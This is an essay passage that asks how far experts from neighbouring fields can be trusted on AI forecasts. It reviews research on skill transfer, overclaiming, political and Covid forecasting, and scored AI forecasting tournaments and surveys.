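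Some people think that doubt should make us take AI risk more seriously. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how public debates handle risk, argues that the bar for setting aside concerns about existential risk from AI is "exceedingly high", and that we should therefore be sceptical of people who are too dismissive, even experts in AI. This is sensible advice about precautions, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. But it doesn't show that a forecast of 3% is less accurate than one of 90%. A reader could think Marcus's 3% is the better estimate and still want governments to act, since a 3% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk.

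Asking people who have studied the question for longer still leaves the choice of whom to believe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Ballantyne's argument applies to both groups and gives no way to choose between them.

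Readers who try to choose for themselves face a version of the same problem. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, examines five signs that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for deciding which expert to trust: performance in debate, agreement from other experts, appraisal by people qualified to assess experts, interests and biases, and track record. Levy accepts that people use these signs and that they can help, but he thinks that using them to settle a real dispute takes expertise that novices lack. For example, agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they have not just copied each other. Scientists have to rely on each other's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when they rely on it too much. Levy concludes that novices can use the signs only to extend trust they already have, so people who start by trusting the wrong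 sources will tend to keep trusting them.

Levy's pessimism seems right for arguments about whether a superintelligence would seek power, where a lay reader can easily mistake fluency for knowledge. It seems too strong for forecasts with public outcomes. Someone who knows no machine learning can still check whether a model passed a particular exam by the date a forecaster gave, if someone recorded the question and the probability beforehand. It is harder to decide how much success on such questions should count when the same person forecasts a catastrophe.

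## Whether skill at judgment carries over to another field

A physicist who has been right about physics for thirty years has some skill that other people lack, and readers who defer to that physicist about AI assume that the skill carries over. Psychologists call the successful use of knowledge or skill from one setting in another "transfer", and they have run experiments on it for more than a century. Most of these experiments test students on puzzles, so they are only suggestive evidence of how well a professor will forecast. A smaller group of studies has scored experts' predictions, including some outside the expert's speciality.

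### Near and far transfer

Near transfer means applying a skill in a similar setting, as when students solve exam problems of a kind they have practised. Far transfer means applying it in a setting that looks unrelated, as when a chess player uses ideas about controlling the board in a political campaign.

Near transfer can work well. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys in Cincinnati fired BB guns at a target under water. The researchers first taught one group how light bends as it enters water, so the target is not where it seems to be. When they moved the target to a new depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had only practised. Ballantyne adds that there would be no telling whether the lesson would still help if the water were replaced with a different liquid.

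Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), argue that the distance of transfer has nine dimensions. Three concern what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and how much the person has to recall or recognise unprompted. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether others are present, and the medium. Barnett and Ceci think it misguided to estimate a single size for far transfer, since studies of it differ on so many dimensions. These differences may partly explain why the research remains so divided. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes some researchers who find transfer very hard to detect and others who see it everywhere.

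On this view, the distance between physics and AI depends on what the physicist is doing. Fitting a growth curve to AI test scores, at a desk with the data available, is close to ordinary work in physics. Giving a podcast host a probability of human extinction differs from that work in subject, purpose, social setting and medium.

### Knowing a method and noticing where it applies

In 1980 the psychologists Gick and Holyoak published *Analogical Problem Solving*, a set of experiments on a medical puzzle. A doctor wants to destroy a tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would leave it unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

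Before seeing the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines prevent the general from sending the whole army down one road, so small groups take different roads and arrive together. Other students read a version in which the general splits the army the same way, but for a parade that the whole country can see.

| What the students had before the puzzle | Share who found all or part of the solution |
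|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| The parade story, with advice that it might help | 49% |
| The fortress story, with advice that it might help | 76% |
| The fortress story and two irrelevant ones, memorised, with advice that one might help | 92% |
| The same three stories, memorised, with no advice | 20% |

The last two percentages come from small groups, 11 people out of 12 and 3 out of 15. Gick and Holyoak suspected that only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but 12 of the 15 said it had not occurred to them to use any of the stories. Pedone (2001) describes a similar pattern across the wider set of experiments, in which about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% solve it with one, and another 50% or so solve it after a hint.

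Ballantyne rightly cites these experiments as a case of failed transfer, but omits the useful detail that nearly everyone could apply the general's method once they were told to look for it. Their difficulty was in noticing that it applied. An adjacent-field expert may likewise have a method that AI researchers need and not see where it fits. A colleague in AI could supply the hint, which an expert forecasting alone would not get.

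People also carry over methods that do not fit. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students had to work out for themselves how the general should attack. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That idea fails because the healthy tissue would still receive the same treatment as the tumour. Even a good analogy can reduce the number of other ideas people come up with. Students who had read the fortress story produced 1.17 other ideas on average, against 2.12 for those who had read nothing.

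Education researchers call it "overzealous" transfer when people apply what they've learned to a problem it doesn't fit. In one study that Ballantyne describes, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number. One child, who added the animals and answered 36, explained that this was the kind of thing you do in problems like that.

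With his Compton calculation, Tegmark attempts to transfer reasoning from nuclear physics to AI. Compton's problem concerned physical reactions whose rates physicists could measure or calculate, but nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for people's control of a superintelligence. The comparison may still be a good argument for making companies calculate the risk, though it doesn't make their calculations as reliable as Compton's. Readers can test such analogies as Gick and Holyoak's successful students did, by matching the parts one at a time (rays to soldiers, tumour to fortress) and checking whether any are missing.

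### Historians outside their own period

Students who have just read a story are a poor model for professionals with decades of practice. Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist, ran a more relevant study in 1991. He asked eight historians and eight very good high-school students to think aloud as they read conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolution began. Four of the historians specialised in American history, and the others worked on subjects such as Japan, the Middle Ages and British prisons.

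These four knew little about the Revolution. In an article for the American Historical Association (1992), Wineburg reports that they averaged 35% on a quiz drawn from a school textbook, and two of them scored below 20%. Three of the four specialists knew most of the answers.

Historians working outside their specialty still read the documents like historians. Wineburg (1991) reports in *On the Reading of Historical Texts* that historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98% of the time, compared with 31% for students. The medievalist noticed that a colonial letter blamed the king's ministers while professing loyalty to the king, a kind of point the specialists also noticed. Historians also agreed more about which documents to trust. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.14 among students, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The historians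 ranked a school textbook as the least trustworthy document, below a historical novel, while three of the students ranked it at or near the top.

Ballantyne uses this study to rank specialists first, other historians second and students last. If the same pattern holds for AI, an adjacent-field expert should do better than a layperson and worse than an AI researcher. The closer the expert's field is to AI, the smaller the gap with the researcher should be.

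The evidence for the lower half of that ranking is much better than for the upper half. Wineburg reports a wide gap between historians and students, but in these two accounts he mostly describes other historians as taking the same approach as specialists, with less detailed knowledge. "Better" is also hard to define here, because he deliberately chose documents that gave no right answer. Historians agreed with one another, but a whole profession can be wrong, and their readings can't be checked against an outcome the way a forecast eventually can.

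In *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, a later study (Wineburg, 1998), two professors of American history read seven documents bearing on Lincoln's views about race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, and the other had not studied the period closely since graduate school. The specialist identified the main issues after 4 minutes and the non-specialist after 43. The non-specialist admitted confusion or ignorance 21 times, against the specialist's 7, and referred back to earlier documents 20 times, against 3. By the end he had reached roughly the point where the specialist began.

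Fourteen trainee teachers had read the same documents in an earlier study, and they handled their ignorance differently. Some took Lincoln's words at face value, while others explained his contradictions by thinking of modern speech writers and spin doctors.

A comparison of two people proves little in general, but it does show what one neighbour needed to catch up. He had the relevant documents in front of him, spent nearly two hours on them, and kept saying what he did not understand. An adjacent expert who has spent months reading AI research could meet those conditions, but one who answers a journalist's question on the spot probably can't.

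Wineburg borrows a distinction between specialist and general expertise from Patel and Groen, two researchers on medical expertise. Patients want a heart specialist for heart surgery, but if they have a heart attack on an aeroplane, they hope for any doctor on board. Forecasting next year's AI test scores is more like the surgery, since there are specialists to ask. General good judgment may be the best thing available for forecasting extinction, which is more like the emergency on the plane, but it isn't necessarily good enough.

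Other researchers have repeated the Lexington task, but without the comparison that matters most here, between specialists and historians of other periods. Marino mentions three studies that used the same procedure with teachers, student teachers and school students. Cowgill and Waring (2017), in *Historical Thinking*, compared students with teachers.

In *Revisiting Lexington Green*, Jay (2021) gave the task to ten students from a school that taught historical thinking in all its history courses. They checked and compared sources more often than the 1991 students did, but tended to stop after sorting them into reliable and unreliable. They had learned the procedure without the understanding behind it. Someone new to AI could similarly learn to ask whether a test's questions were in a model's training data, and still not know how much to discount the score if they were.

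### Confidence beyond one's knowledge

The neighbouring historian did well partly because he noticed what he didn't know. Several psychologists have tested whether experts generally do.

In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning published *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, five studies with about 570 participants. They asked people to rate their own knowledge of a subject and then say how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim to recognise invented financial terms, whatever their actual knowledge. Warning participants that some terms were invented did not remove the pattern. In the last study, the researchers made some people feel more expert in geography, and those people claimed familiarity with more places that do not exist.

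The study's participants considered themselves knowledgeable but were not necessarily experts, and they overclaimed within the subject they felt sure of. For example, people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed about biology. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, went beyond this evidence on both counts when it concluded that experts have "a particular vulnerability" to overclaiming. The study gives no reason to expect an eminent physicist to overclaim about AI, unless the physicist also feels knowledgeable about AI.

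The same team later found the opposite effect for real knowledge. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and report that the more people knew about a topic, the less they claimed to recognise invented terms. Comparisons of experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology pointed the same way. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who considered themselves experts. Together, the two papers suggest that people who wrongly consider themselves experts will overclaim the most. A famous scientist who has read a few popular articles about AI could easily fit that description, although neither paper tested famous scientists on a neighbouring field.

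Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) tested how well people judge their own ability to explain things. Participants rated how well they could explain various topics, wrote full explanations, and then rated themselves again. People with more education judged themselves accurately on everyday topics but overrated themselves on topics from their own college subject, apparently because they had not realised how much detail they had forgotten. These "experts" had a degree in the subject but were not working researchers, and the finding concerns the field they had studied, not an adjacent one. The study seems most relevant to scientists who once took a course in neural networks or worked on them long ago.

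In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how sure they were of each answer. Experts were less overconfident overall. But when they were wrong, which is when lower confidence would help most, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. The Templeton Foundation's *the overconfidence game* notes that experts could be less overconfident overall because they get more answers right.

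Experts who change fields can become more overconfident just by staying as confident as they were. Suppose an expert claims to be 85% sure of every answer. If 80% of the answers are right in the expert's own field, the overconfidence is 5 percentage points. If only 60% are right in a neighbouring field, it rises to 25 points. These figures are invented, and Han and Dunning tested people only inside their fields. Whether experts are overconfident in general is less clear. *Are experts overconfident?*, a review of research from several disciplines, finds some studies that report overconfidence, others that report underconfidence, and at least three different meanings of "overconfidence".

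### Political forecasts inside and outside a speciality

Philip Tetlock tested the graded prediction on real forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Many participants answered questions both inside and outside their own region or subject.

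The specialists were no more accurate than experts forecasting outside their speciality, though both groups did better than Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings. Tetlock's explanation is that knowledge stops improving forecasts quite early. Someone who follows the news carefully already has most of the knowledge that helps, and a specialist's additional knowledge can just as easily supply reasons to believe a dramatic story.

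The specialists forecast badly, so matching them did not show much skill. On some measures they would have done better by giving each of the three answers an equal chance. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue, beat both groups of experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

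Tetlock also found that doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made little difference to how well experts forecast. Better-known experts were less well calibrated than obscure ones. He measured fame partly by counting search-engine results, which reflect public attention more than eminence. But his finding still applies to the adjacent-field experts whose AI forecasts reach newspaper readers, because they are the ones who get public attention.

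Tetlock found that the style of thinking mattered more than any of this. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range forecasts within their own speciality, where they had the most material for defending their idea.

The visiting experts in this study were political analysts who had moved to another region or topic. They shared methods, newspapers and often training with the specialists, so in Barnett and Ceci's terms this is near transfer on almost every dimension. The result supports taking an AI researcher seriously on a neighbouring branch of AI, but it is very little evidence for or against doing the same with a cosmologist.

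### Whether eminence predicts accuracy

Tetlock measured his experts' fame, which is only a proxy for eminence. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope measured eminence directly in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid thousands of online workers to press two keys in turn for ten minutes under different incentives, such as various rates of pay, a donation to charity, or a comparison with other workers. They then showed 208 academics the results of three of these treatments and asked them to forecast the other fifteen.

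Neither citations, academic rank, field nor experience with similar experiments predicted accuracy. As a group, the academics made smaller errors than students and online workers, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. The average of the academics' forecasts was closer to the truth than 96% of their individual forecasts, so a reader would almost certainly have done better to use that average than to rely on the most distinguished academic.

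DellaVigna and Pope compared academics who all worked on relevant subjects. Their result means that once a reader knows someone is competent in the area, learning that they are also eminent adds little or nothing. It does not mean that a highly cited economist knows no more than a passer-by. The study included no one in the position of an adjacent expert on AI, whose competence in the area is itself in doubt and would have to be inferred from a prize in another field.

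Evidence from cancer research points the other way. Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast whether repeats of six published experiments would succeed. On average, they gave a 75% chance of a statistically significant result, but none of the five repeats completed by then produced one. Researchers with a higher h-index, a combined measure of how many papers someone has published and how often they are cited, were more accurate, while those who knew most about the particular topic were less accurate.

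This is weak evidence that eminent people forecast better. All five outcomes favoured the most pessimistic forecasters, so the study cannot separate good judgment from pessimism. Forecasting records on AI have a similar weakness. A person who always expects rapid progress will look skilful as long as models keep passing tests.

### Forecasts about a new disease

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to forecast the effects of Covid by the end of the year. The experts included epidemiologists and statisticians. Each person answered four questions, on subjects such as the number of deaths, by giving a range they were 75% sure would contain the true figure.

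If people had been well calibrated, three-quarters of their ranges would have contained the truth. The share was 44% for the experts, 12% for the public, and 16% for the members of the public who scored best on a numeracy test. The experts were also more accurate, although they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would become.

The comparison with numerate laypeople is the most useful here because many people trust physicists and engineers on AI for their skill with numbers. On Covid, skill with numbers raised the share of successful ranges by only 4 percentage points, while professional knowledge raised it by 32. Physicists have much more than basic numeracy, but the result suggests that the experts' advantage came from knowing something about epidemics, or about data like these, and that general cleverness would not have replaced that knowledge.

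The study did not measure eminence, and it grouped epidemiologists with people in neighbouring fields such as statistics, so it can't show how much worse the neighbours did. Its forecasting task resembles AI forecasting more than Tetlock's questions do, because the virus was new, early growth was fast, and the outcome depended on how governments and the public reacted. One large difference is that epidemiologists had records of many earlier epidemics and well-tested equations for how infections spread. AI researchers have trends in computing power and test scores, but no earlier case of a machine that outperformed people at most tasks.

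### Social scientists against simple models

Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) ran two tournaments in which social scientists forecast monthly changes in American society, including political polarisation, life satisfaction, and racial and gender bias. In the first, 86 teams received past data and submitted 359 forecasts covering a year. In the second, six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts, some of them revised from the first round.

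On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean or a straight line through past data, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had scientific expertise in the particular subject, were interdisciplinary, or used simple models and relied on past data.

Specialists did beat others in the same broad discipline, which partly restores the ranking that Tetlock's study removed. The results also give some support to Ballantyne's advice to bring in colleagues from other fields. But the accurate teams may have been more careful in other ways, so adding an economist to a team of psychologists may not improve its forecasts.

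A more recent study found a small advantage for specialists within a single science. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The neuroscientists averaged 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66% among the fifth of answers for which they rated their expertise on the topic highest. Language models averaged 81%. The summaries described finished experiments rather than future events, but choosing between possible results is a large part of forecasting research.

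### How far politics and medicine resemble AI

The graded prediction fits these studies fairly well. Experts on or near the subject usually beat laypeople, clearly on Covid and in politics, though not in Grossmann's tournaments. Specialists have a smaller advantage over experts in neighbouring fields, and sometimes none. No study scored people forecasting as far from their own field as a physicist is from AI, so where such a person would fall between laypeople and specialists is a guess. A physicist's expertise is probably closer to what is needed for questions about trends in data than for questions about how institutions behave.

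The success of simple rules may not carry over to AI at all. Defence budgets and life satisfaction usually change slowly, so a rule that predicts more of the same is hard to beat. But the best models' scores on the MMLU exam doubled in three years, so a forecaster who predicted no change would have been far off. Extending a steep trend would have worked much better until the scores approached 100% and the trend had to flatten. Extrapolation is useful only to a forecaster who knows which quantity to extend and how long its trend can continue, and specialists may have a larger advantage in judging this in AI than in politics.

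Fields also differ in how long experts have to learn before the subject changes. Wineburg's second historian could catch up in an afternoon because Lincoln's letters were a fixed set of documents. A political analyst's picture of a country may stay roughly right for a decade. But an adjacent expert who carefully studied language models in 2023 was studying systems that people had largely stopped using by 2026.

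All of these studies scored judgments against answers that became known within minutes, months or, for some of Tetlock's questions, several years, so they bear on forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The nearest thing to evidence about the probability of catastrophe is Tetlock's finding that experts who called an event impossible were wrong about 15% of the time. This is a reason to distrust anyone who rules out a catastrophe, but it doesn't imply a 15% chance of one, because Tetlock's "impossible" events were mostly ordinary political changes that had happened before in other countries.

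## How AI researchers and other groups have scored on AI forecasts

A physicist's poor record on AI is a reason to trust physicists less than AI researchers only if AI researchers have done better. For decades nobody could compare their records, because people mostly predicted when human-level AI would arrive, which was far off, and seldom gave probabilities. Since 2022, researchers have put the same questions, with specific deadlines, to AI researchers, other specialists, skilled generalist forecasters and members of the public. Some of those deadlines have passed, and nearly all the answers that can now be scored are about what AI can do.

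### Predictions from before 2020

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after making their prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts.

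That last finding is based on a mistake. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that described how each person reached their prediction, and they agreed that they had misread it. Even a correct comparison would have shown only whether the two groups gave similar dates, not which group was more accurate, since many of the dates were still in the future.

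In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), gives the date by which the typical respondent thought AI had a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. Four of these forecasts are fairly easy to check.

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | What happened |
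|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a description | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best student got 90 |
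| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022 |

When a well-calibrated group gives dates by which it thinks events have a 50% chance of happening, about half of those dates should prove too early and half too late, so an error of three years is unremarkable. An error of 25 years on the Putnam math competition is much harder to excuse. AI researchers' forecasts were far too late for competition mathematics and too early for laundry, so shifting them all by the same number of years would not have corrected them.

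The same researchers gave 2061 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median in the 2023 survey, 2047, was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. A group whose median forecast moves that far in a year probably didn't know much about the date.

Hinton's best-known forecast failed in a different way. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years have passed. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and The New York Times reported that year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, where he thought he had been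 wrong about the timing but not the direction. This may be fair as a forecast of capability, but his advice was about careers, which also depend on hospitals, insurers and radiologists' other work. He was an outsider on how hospitals would use the software, although his expertise as an AI researcher did cover how well it would read scans.

Some early forecasters look much better. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AI would arrive, with a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. Neither 2028 nor 2029 has passed yet. But Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, which is closer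 to Legg's and Kurzweil's dates than to 2061.

Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts are easy to overrate, because people remember the two partly for having given dates that now look plausible. Kurzweil also made well over a hundred other dated predictions in 1999. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong later judged fewer than half of those for 2009 to be true or mostly true, whereas Kurzweil had counted 86% of his predictions as correct.

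### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of specialists with generalists began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, recruited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants had four months to debate and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Published accounts differ on the mix of participants, but the institute counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a track record of accurate forecasts, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament on world politics run by an American intelligence research agency.

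By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
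| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question and score each group's figure as one forecast, the domain experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would score. The domain experts were still clearly less wrong, giving the Olympiad result nearly four times the superforecasters' probability and the other three results more than twice.

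These four results overlap as tests of judgment because the same improvements in language models led to all of them. Anyone who expected fast progress in general would have done well on every row, whether or not they understood mathematics contests or reading tests.

The climate questions partly test whether the specialists were knowledgeable or just optimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters thought machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and domain experts thought 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The domain experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time they were less accurate. Each subject had different experts, so these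 results don't show that the AI specialists were merely lucky. They do suggest that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which improves their scores only when progress is fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. We can't tell how much of this gap came from the public knowing less and how much from their having less practice or time.

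Simple rules, such as predicting no change or extending the current trend, did better than individual forecasters. The median of all the participants' forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI was the exception, because a forecaster who predicted no change would have given the Olympiad gold medal no chance.

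### Experts answering outside their own field

The tournament's closest match to an adjacent-field expert is a specialist in another subject, such as nuclear weapons, who answered questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares superforecasters with experts answering within their own subject, and gives no separate score for experts answering outside it. If the 0.18 figure covers those experts too, they were at worst slightly less accurate than everyone else. But that figure pools all 38 questions, and only some of them were about AI, where knowledge of AI seems to have helped.

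*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. The post pools all the tournament's experts because few AI specialists answered some of the questions about AI. About two-thirds of the experts specialised in AI or in existential risk generally, and most of the rest came from other fields. The experts expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 5.7% to 19.5% a year. Superforecasters expected 6.4% to 11%, and Epoch AI's own range was 34% to 91%. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of training the most advanced models had more than doubled every year since 2016, so all three ranges were too low. The experts from other fields may have pulled the group's forecast down, but the pooled figures can't show whether they did.

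A 2025 study of biology and AI is a better test of neighbouring expertise because its questions were about AI's ability to do the experts' own work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how AI might change the risk of people causing an epidemic, by accident or on purpose. One question was when an AI system would match a team of leading virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought this would not happen until 2030 or later. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level in early 2025, before the study came out.

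The biologists knew better than almost anyone how hard the laboratory problems were. To forecast when AI would solve them, they also needed to know how fast AI systems were improving, and perhaps to have tried the latest ones. This is the problem Ballantyne describes, in which experts have only half the evidence needed to answer a hybridized question. The generalist forecasters also predicted dates that were much too late, so the mistake wasn't limited to biologists.

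The same experts' median estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached the virologists' level. Nobody can score that fivefold increase yet. The experts' poor forecast of AI's abilities is only a weak reason to doubt it, because the increase depends on how people make and spread pathogens, which biosecurity experts study. But their error about timing makes the higher estimate more pressing, because AI had already reached the virologists' level.

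### People who follow AI closely

A different group made better forecasts about AI tests. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would develop over the year. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

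| Test | Score when people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

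The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened, so many people may have been forecasting a rise of 16 points rather than 38. Even so, this crowd of mostly junior people came much closer in forecasting one year ahead than the tournament's eminent and highly skilled participants did in forecasting three years ahead. A shorter horizon makes forecasting easier, and people who read an AI newsletter had presumably seen the latest trends, but neither advantage requires a distinguished career.

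Their forecasts of how AI would affect the world were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median forecast was a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger rating for its models in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each.

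Epoch AI suggests that people had less data to extrapolate for real-world effects than for test scores, which seems a good explanation for most of these errors. It fits the revenue forecasts less well, because many respondents did extend a trend. They assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts about the tests than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. A year of test scores therefore did almost nothing to show which group's longer-range view was right. As Epoch AI notes, two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about whether the tests measure anything that matters.

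### A panel of computer scientists, economists and policy experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same experts over several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three monthly surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The researchers chose people governments would be likely to consult, including 12 from Time magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

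LEAP compares forecasts from economists and policy experts, who work in fields adjacent to AI research, with those from computer scientists and company staff. Murphy and colleagues report that the differences between professions are small, rarely statistically significant, and not consistent in direction. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions.

Similar forecasts will earn similar scores, so on these questions a reader would lose little accuracy by asking an economist instead of a computer scientist. The forecasts are probably similar because many of the economists on the panel study the effects of AI, which makes them atypical, and because LEAP gives everyone background information and past data with each question. This material supplies some of the evidence an outsider would otherwise lack, and an economist asked about AI on the radio doesn't get it. The panel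 has no separate category for physicists or cognitive scientists, and Murphy and colleagues have not yet published accuracy by profession.

The forecasts that have resolved so far suggest that the whole panel was too cautious. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

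A reader who commented on that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. Counting problems solved by any model, AI went from three to five, a smaller jump than the rise in the best single-model score from one to five. That's a fair point about how much AI had improved, but the forecasting question was about the best score by a single model, and the experts' forecast for 2030 came true about five years early.

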